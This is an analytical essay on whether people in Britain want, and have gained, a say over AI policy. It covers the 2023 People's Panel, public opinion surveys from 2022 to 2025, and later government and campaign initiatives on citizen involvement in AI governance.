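This is convincing for many uses of AI. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to decide that a human being should pass sentence in court. It is less convincing for frontier AI, because so much of the argument is about facts. Suppose a new model would speed up cancer research but might also help somebody make a dangerous virus. How much danger to accept for better treatment is a question of values, and a carer has as much right to answer it as a minister. Whether the chance of disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million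 is a technical question, and the sensible decision may well depend on the answer. Lay members would have to rely on experts for it, as jurors do with forensic evidence. If the experts disagreed by that much, both lay members and ministers would struggle to decide.

The panel did not test this. Members spent most of the week on work, education, health and everyday tools, and they asked for safety systems against weapons without having to choose a particular system. Margaret Colling, another member, said the public could form opinions on anything "pertaining to our daily lives" if it had the relevant information. The panel is reasonable evidence for her claim, but not for a claim about biological weapons or loss of control.

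### Eleven people and one week

The panel was small even for a mini-public. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) gives the usual size of a citizens' jury as 12 to 24 people, meeting for two to seven days. According to Brookings, an American assembly on AI had 40 randomly selected members and lasted eight days. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes citizens' assemblies of about 100 people that deliberate for around 20 days, but also councils of 15 that meet for one or two days.

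Balancing the sample on seven traits helped only to a limited extent, because twelve people can represent at most twelve combinations of those traits. Even if each trait had only two categories, there would be 128 combinations. The organisers could include young people and people from deprived rural areas, but not many people who were both.

Recruitment is a bigger concern. *From Clicks to Consensus* explains that organisers of a typical mini-public invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. The Sortition Foundation instead wrote to people who had already joined a list, so the panel's members had selected themselves twice, by joining the list and by replying. People who would never join such a list had no chance of a place.

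The organisers wrote in the AI Fringe report that no one group can speak for the entire public and that members did not agree on everything. They claimed only that the panel added views that would otherwise have been missing. That claim is fair, but elsewhere they called the members "representative", and the list of recommendations does not show who disagreed with what.

The panel also had less time than the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends for a high-quality process, which is at least four full days in person. The panel met on four days, but Tuesday was a half-day and the presentation took up Friday afternoon. Members also spent many of the other hours listening to AI Fringe speakers. Connected by Data saw the speed as an achievement, because members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion. It hoped this showed that public deliberation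 could keep up with the technology.

Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried beforehand that such a fast process would not allow proper deliberation. Afterwards she thought the intensity had created momentum and helped members trust each other, and she began using "lightning deliberation" in other work. She was assessing her own firm's project, but her account is plausible for the discussions. It is less convincing for the drafting, because members had one morning to write seven recommendations and review two events, which left perhaps half an hour for each recommendation. This may be why several of them are so vague.

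### Fear, hope and the organisers' influence

Tennison and Davies wrote that members' main emotion at the start was fear, and that they grew more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. The early mood may have been less gloomy than that. When the organisers asked for one word on the introductory call, the answers included "curious", "intrigued" and "potential" as well as "frightened" and "nervous".

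During a week of talks, panel members heard from technology executives, enthusiastic scientists and critics of the industry. The talks do not seem to have simply won members over to AI, since they asked for a global governing body and laws with penalties. One member said on Wednesday, "I'm still on the fence about AI".

A better objection is that some of the reassurance was temporary. Members learned that a model depends on its training data by seeing that ChatGPT lacked information about recent events, and that lesson remains true. But chatbots can now search the web, so anyone who felt calmer because AI lacked current information would have to reconsider. A panel that meets only once cannot reconsider, which is a good reason for the members' request to continue.

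The organisers' cause is a more serious problem. Connected by Data campaigns for public participation, and KCESP, one of its partners, described it as a "campaign group". Tennison and Davies wrote that, among other tasks, they asked members to envision how people might be involved in future decisions about AI. Three of the seven recommendations called for citizens to be involved. As with the Council's call for legislation, nobody can tell whether members would have raised the subject unprompted. The training fund and the request for more on climate change have less to do with the organisers' cause, and are probably a better guide to what members cared about.

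*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies the major weakness of citizens' assemblies as this dependence on sponsors and organising committees, who choose the experts and set the priorities. Hopkins Van Mil ran the sessions, which provided some distance, but Connected by Data designed the panel, published the daily bulletins and edited the panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report.

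The evaluation does not remove the doubt, because the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for it while also supporting the panel and advising on it. Davies said the evaluator helped the team to "adjust as we go", which is useful during a project but makes the result harder to judge from outside. Connected by Data did publish the evaluation, but a funder with no part in the panel would have been better.

Finally, nobody had to respond to the panel's recommendations. According to the OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, the public authority that commissions a process should publicly commit to responding to its recommendations. No public authority had commissioned the People's Panel. An official had answered members' questions on Thursday, but the government had not promised to respond to what they recommended.

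## Do people in Britain want a say over AI, and have they gained one since 2023?

The People's Panel showed what eleven people concluded after a week in London, but not whether others in Britain wanted a say in decisions about AI. On 26 October 2023, six days before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of 30 studies of public attitudes, most of them from the UK. Fourteen were representative surveys, nine were deliberative processes, six used interviews or focus groups, and one was peer research, in which people study their own community.

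People's attitudes to AI depended heavily on how it was used. They generally welcomed it in science and in some parts of health care, but worried about it replacing human judgement in hiring, lending or deciding who gets welfare benefits. They wanted an independent regulator with "teeth", an explanation of decisions that affected them and a way to appeal. They trusted private companies less than other bodies to develop and regulate AI. When the Office for National Statistics asked whether AI would be good or bad for society, the most common answer was somewhere in between.

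Field Reid and colleagues called their work a rapid review, not a comprehensive or systematic one, so another team might have picked a different 30 studies. They assessed how rigorous each study was and acknowledged that the research underrepresented some groups and parts of the world. Some of the studies were the institute's own, including the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Council members had already used the word "teeth", and the review's warning against a "two-tiered society" repeats one of the pandemic juries' red lines. The review therefore doesn't independently support what the Council and the juries concluded.

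The reviewers also found that people want "a meaningful say over decisions that affect their everyday lives". This is harder to establish than a wish for regulation, because someone can want strict rules and be happy for Parliament to write them. Some of the most direct evidence comes from mini-publics. Council members wanted the public to help write or oversee the law, and the pandemic jurors wanted seats on an independent body. But these people had agreed to spend days discussing data and technology, and anyone who thought the subject best left to experts had a good reason to decline. Taking part may also have made members keener on public participation.

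A survey of the general population largely avoids this problem. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that many respondents to a poll for Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, wanted the public to have a greater voice in decisions about AI in public services. However, agreeing with that in a questionnaire requires no commitment. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would give up a weekend for a citizens' jury, or accept its verdict if they disagreed with it.

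### Surveys from 2022 to 2025

The Ada Lovelace Institute has run two large surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports on one of them, a survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain conducted in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. People on the whole saw 11 of the 17 technologies in the survey as beneficial. Nine in ten saw software that detects the risk of cancer as beneficial, while 55 per cent were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants.

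The second wave, published in March 2025, is the better guide to recent opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's new edition of *How do people feel about AI?* draws on a standing panel run by the National Centre for Social Research, which recruits its members by random invitation. Researchers invited 5,650 members at random, and 3,513 replied between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The response rate was 62 per cent, but this leaves out everyone who had refused to join the panel. The researchers included extra people with low incomes or poor digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, so that they could report those groups' views separately.

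This time the questionnaire covered six uses of AI from the 2022 survey and two new ones, mental health chatbots and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. People saw about as much benefit as before in most of the repeated uses, but they were more worried. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six in 2022, but for only three in 2024: assessing cancer risk, assessing loan repayments and facial recognition in policing. Concern about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44 to 59 per cent. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 per cent.

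Chance cannot explain these increases, since each wave has a margin of error of roughly two points. Adding Northern Ireland, which the first survey left out, cannot explain them either, because it has only about 3 per cent of the UK's population. But many of the opinions were probably new. Only 18 per cent of people had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. If everyone answered both questions, at least two in five people were concerned about a use of AI they had first heard of in the questionnaire. Their concern may be reasonable, but nobody knows whether they would still be concerned after a morning's discussion with a benefits official and a claimant.

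Attitudes also varied between groups. On police use of facial recognition, 39 per cent of the public were concerned, compared with 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people. Black and Asian respondents were also more worried about false accusations. People on lower incomes were more likely to think that concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits, even after the researchers allowed for other demographic differences. A minister who looked only at the national average would miss that most Black and Asian people are concerned about facial recognition. This is one reason why campaigners want the people most affected by AI to be involved, as well as a cross-section of the country.

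In late 2025 the institute polled another 1,928 adults, this time only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion piece by one of the institute's associate directors, reported that 89 per cent thought companies should not roll out AI products until they were proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Eighty-four per cent worried that the government would favour technology companies over the public when regulating AI. Only 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

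The question about safety mentions a downside only vaguely. Respondents might have answered differently if the delay had applied to a particular tool that finds tumours doctors miss. "Proved to be safe" could also mean six months of tests to one person and an impossible standard to another. The result is good evidence that people want caution, but a regulator can't tell from it how much they want.

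This poll bears more directly on whether people want a say. Parker wrote that the people who most expected AI to affect them badly, such as older people and those without higher education, also felt least able to shape the rules. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* likewise reported that the public felt excluded from decisions about AI, though people who feel excluded do not necessarily want to take part. It is unclear how much of this feeling is specific to AI, because large majorities in Britain have long felt powerless to influence decisions, according to King's College London's *Big decline in belief public services are listening* (2025). The share who believed that most public services were ready to listen to complaints fell from 49 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2025. Pollsters could test whether AI is different by asking the same people how much say they feel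 they have over AI, housing and taxes.

In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the risks of AI, the polling company YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### Do people have a right to a say, or do they just need to trust AI?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's founding principle is that decisions about AI are legitimate only if they include the views and experience of the people it affects most. On this view, low trust is a sign that decision-makers have left people out, and the remedy is to involve them.

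The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, argued in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that the Labour government's plans for economic growth depend on people trusting AI services and using AI tools at work. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults for the institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025. To build trust, the institute proposed testing AI thoroughly, regulating it proportionately and running a national programme of outreach and communication, according to a summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*.

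Ministers have tended to talk the same way. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in January 2025 that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence".

The two sides have much in common. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AI to deserve the public's trust, and did not propose publicity alone. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by CIR Magazine, argued that the government's bet on AI cannot succeed without trust, because people who feel unprotected are less likely to adopt new technology. Nesta combined the two arguments. Peach's *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* argues for involving people partly because public services lack the "social license" to use AI without public involvement.

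Their differences become clear when people gain trust in AI without gaining influence over it, or the reverse. Suppose a council wants to use software to detect benefit fraud, and an advertising campaign persuades most residents to accept it without changing the software. Anyone mainly concerned with adoption should be pleased, but anyone who thinks residents have a right to a say should think that nothing has improved. If a citizens' jury examined the software and rejected it, those judgements would be reversed.

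Evidence can settle one part of this disagreement, whether better information makes people more favourable to AI, but the results so far are mixed. In the 2022 survey, people with degrees and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition, benefit-eligibility software or targeted advertising. Field Reid and colleagues also cited American research from 2023 in which concern had grown among people who had heard a lot about AI. Peach, however, argued from Nesta's research that learning about a specific tool and its purpose can turn fear into "more pragmatic criticism", which may still include opposition to the tool.

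The Tony Blair Institute compared people who use AI with people who don't. This cannot show that using AI creates trust, because people who already trust it are more likely to try it. A better test would give a random half of a sample an AI tool to use, then compare trust between the two halves. If the half that used the tool did not trust AI more, the case for a national outreach programme would be much weaker.

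Surveys cannot show whether people have a right to take part in decisions about AI. A claimant whom software had wrongly refused benefits could still deserve a hearing, even if nine in ten people said they had no wish to be involved. Similarly, if most people wanted a veto over a new cancer test, that would not mean patients should have to wait for their approval. A government can learn from surveys that many people are unhappy with how it makes decisions, but it has to make a political judgement about whether to persuade them, regulate companies or share power.

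The wording used to report a poll also matters. Horton wrote that 41 per cent of Nesta's respondents believed AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. Peach, who works for Nesta, described the same 41 per cent as seeing public sector use of AI as "dangerous or unproven". A nurse who thinks a new scheduling tool is unproven may only want a trial first, but would be counted under Horton's wording as wanting a ban.

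### What has changed since the People's Panel

Researchers and public bodies have continued to ask people about particular uses of AI. The Home Office, for instance, cited a public dialogue with under-represented groups in its plans for facial recognition. The second Ada–Turing survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a project funded by the government's main research funding body. The project also produced a workbook for organisations that want to include the public. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined a national poll with a deliberative exercise across the UK. These projects give officials more evidence of public opinion than they had in 2023, but officials can still decide how much notice to take of it.

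Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), published on 2 December, gives some of the reasons for their reluctance. Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and specialists in public participation, concentrating on justice and education. She first asked them to complete a story about a hypothetical case, so that they could be candid without criticising their own departments. Most described a risk-averse culture in which colleagues feared the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. They also said that departments needed realistic budgets, enough time and support from senior officials.

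Eight interviewees are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and all of them had worked on participation projects, so they may have been more frustrated than most civil servants. Connected by Data also wants government to run more of these projects. Still, the explanation is plausible, because an official who convenes a jury on software for sentencing or exam marking risks bad press if the jury objects, and few people would blame the official for not convening one. Interviewees did see the government's enthusiasm for AI as an opportunity, because a few well-designed exercises on AI could make public engagement more normal across the civil service.

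The public's position has changed much less on frontier AI. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027:

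- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The second of these partly resembles the People's Panel's call for transparency, though there is no sign that Burnham took it from the panel. His four guardrails would give the public information and reasons for confidence, but only experts would check the developers. The statement proposed no role for citizens in negotiating the agreement, whereas the panel had asked for a global body in which citizens sat alongside governments.

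Burnham called his appearance "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said his intervention had come from conversations with AI companies, other leaders and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Much the same kinds of people met at Bletchley Park. Urgency is a reasonable excuse for starting with them, since a prime minister who has just been warned about loss of control needs technical advice first. It is a weaker excuse for leaving the public out of the following year, because Connected by Data designed and ran the People's Panel in six weeks.

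Burnham also offered a more principled defence, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". If voters choose the government, they already have a say, and a group of eleven or even a hundred people chosen by lottery has no comparable mandate. This is a serious argument against giving a citizens' panel the final decision, but a weaker one against consulting it, because an election gives each person a single vote to cover AI, hospitals, taxes and everything else.

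Labour's record shows how little control that vote gives people over AI policy. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Parker pointed out that the government had not proposed a bill 18 months after the election, and that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". The government had still not introduced a bill in November 2026. People who voted for Labour because of that promise can withdraw their support at the next election, but until then they have no formal way to hold ministers to it.

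Campaigners are now trying to give citizens the place in international AI talks that they lacked at the 2023 summit. The Citizens' Track on AI aims to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. Its listed supporters, about 30 in all, include the Ada Lovelace Institute and are mostly universities, charities and participation specialists, with no governments or AI companies.

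The campaign launched a white paper in the summer of 2026 and held events in Geneva. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, including practical steps to support a citizens' track there. By September its organisers were holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

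Local assemblies could reach many more people than a single panel in London, including people in countries with little influence over AI companies, but their conclusions would be harder to combine. A village might discuss crop advice from a chatbot while a group in San Francisco discusses job losses, and someone would have to turn both discussions into a message for diplomats. Whoever did so would have considerable influence over what "the public" appeared to want, and the UN would still have to decide whether to take the message into account.
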